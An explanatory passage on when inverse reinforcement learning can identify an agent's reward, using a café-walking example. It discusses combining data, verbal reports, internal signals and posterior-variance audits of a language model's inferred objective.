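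Combining two sources of data doesn't resolve an ambiguity that both leave open. For example, adding comparisons between whole afternoons to a record of ordinary trips leaves the coffee-lover and the fair-weather walker just as hard to tell apart. In a fixed environment, most of the usual kinds of data leave similar ambiguities, so combining them often helps less than changing the environment would.

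Even a vague statement can be useful alongside behaviour. If the woman says that the walk is a chore, the observer learns that its reward is below zero, but not how far below. From this and her ordinary afternoons, he can infer that a cup of coffee is worth more than 2.5 to her. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines language with demonstrations to teach robots what their users want. It notes that commands alone are too ambiguous to capture a person's intentions precisely, and that a demonstration can clarify what a command meant.

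Outside knowledge of some of the rewards can also identify the rest. A soft-optimal policy leaves one number undetermined for each state, so knowing one reward in each state is enough to calculate all the others. Rawat and Rust mention a more general condition, that the observer knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. This condition identifies the true reward only if the policy's expected reward is actually zero for the agent, and not just set to zero by convention. For the firm deciding whether to enter a market, records showing that its used equipment sells for 5 would rule out both false descriptions, which put the scrap value at 0 and 15.

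### Asking the agent or looking inside it

The observer could ask the woman why she goes to the café. Suppose coffee-lovers answer "for the coffee" 90 per cent of the time and walkers 30 per cent of the time. If she gives that answer, the probability that she is a coffee-lover rises from 60 to 82 per cent (odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 2). But if walkers also gave that answer 90 per cent of the time, because it is the usual reason for going to a café, her answer would not change the probability.

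He can't learn these rates by watching ordinary afternoons. He could estimate them by asking people whose motives he already knows, for instance from seeing what they did when the street was closed, but he would have to assume that she answers as they do. She might have less insight into her own motives, or a reason to mislead him. If she hopes he will buy her a coffee machine that she can sell, she'll say she goes for the coffee whatever her motive is.

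Evidence from inside an agent needs interpretation too. Suppose a researcher finds a signal in the woman's brain, or a variable in a program that behaves like her, which rises whenever she is about to set out. It might represent the pleasure of walking or a forecast of the value of the whole trip. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's example of the poker player, the researcher has to know what the variable stands for before using it to infer what the agent wants. Changing the environment can also help distinguish these possibilities. When the street closes, a coffee-lover's forecast of the trip's value should fall, but her reward for the walk itself should stay the same.

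### Inferring a language model's reward

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to the outputs of language models to check what objective a model's behaviour reflects. It also tries to measure how much ambiguity remains. It takes pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula and Bayes' rule to compute a posterior distribution over the parameters of the reward function. It measures non-identifiability by the spread of this distribution, in particular its variance.

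A wide posterior is a sign that a single inferred reward function would be overconfident, but its variance also depends on the amount of data and on the prior. After a hundred ordinary choices, the observer who began with odds of 3 to 2 in favour of coffee has a variance of 6 in his estimate of what a cup is worth to the woman, while the observer who began with odds of 1 to 9 has a variance of 2.25. Both have seen the same behaviour and neither can rule out either motive, so the smaller variance reflects only a more confident prior. To find out how much of the spread more data could remove, an auditor would have to check whether it keeps shrinking as comparisons accumulate and how much it changes under a different prior.

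The audit has two further stages. One uses the posterior's uncertainty to judge where the inferred reward can be trusted, and the other tests whether the reward is useful for training a policy. Success in that test would show that the remaining ambiguity was harmless for that kind of training. But a different reward function might have done equally well, and the two could still assign different rewards on prompts that the test didn't include.

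The result also depends on the assumed link between rewards and outputs. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using models from cognitive science as a second benchmark, to test whether an inferred reward function holds up under different assumptions about how the agent thinks. If the inferred function changes with the assumptions, the outputs alone did not determine it. If it stays the same, the auditor has more reason to trust it, unless all the assumptions are wrong in the same way.
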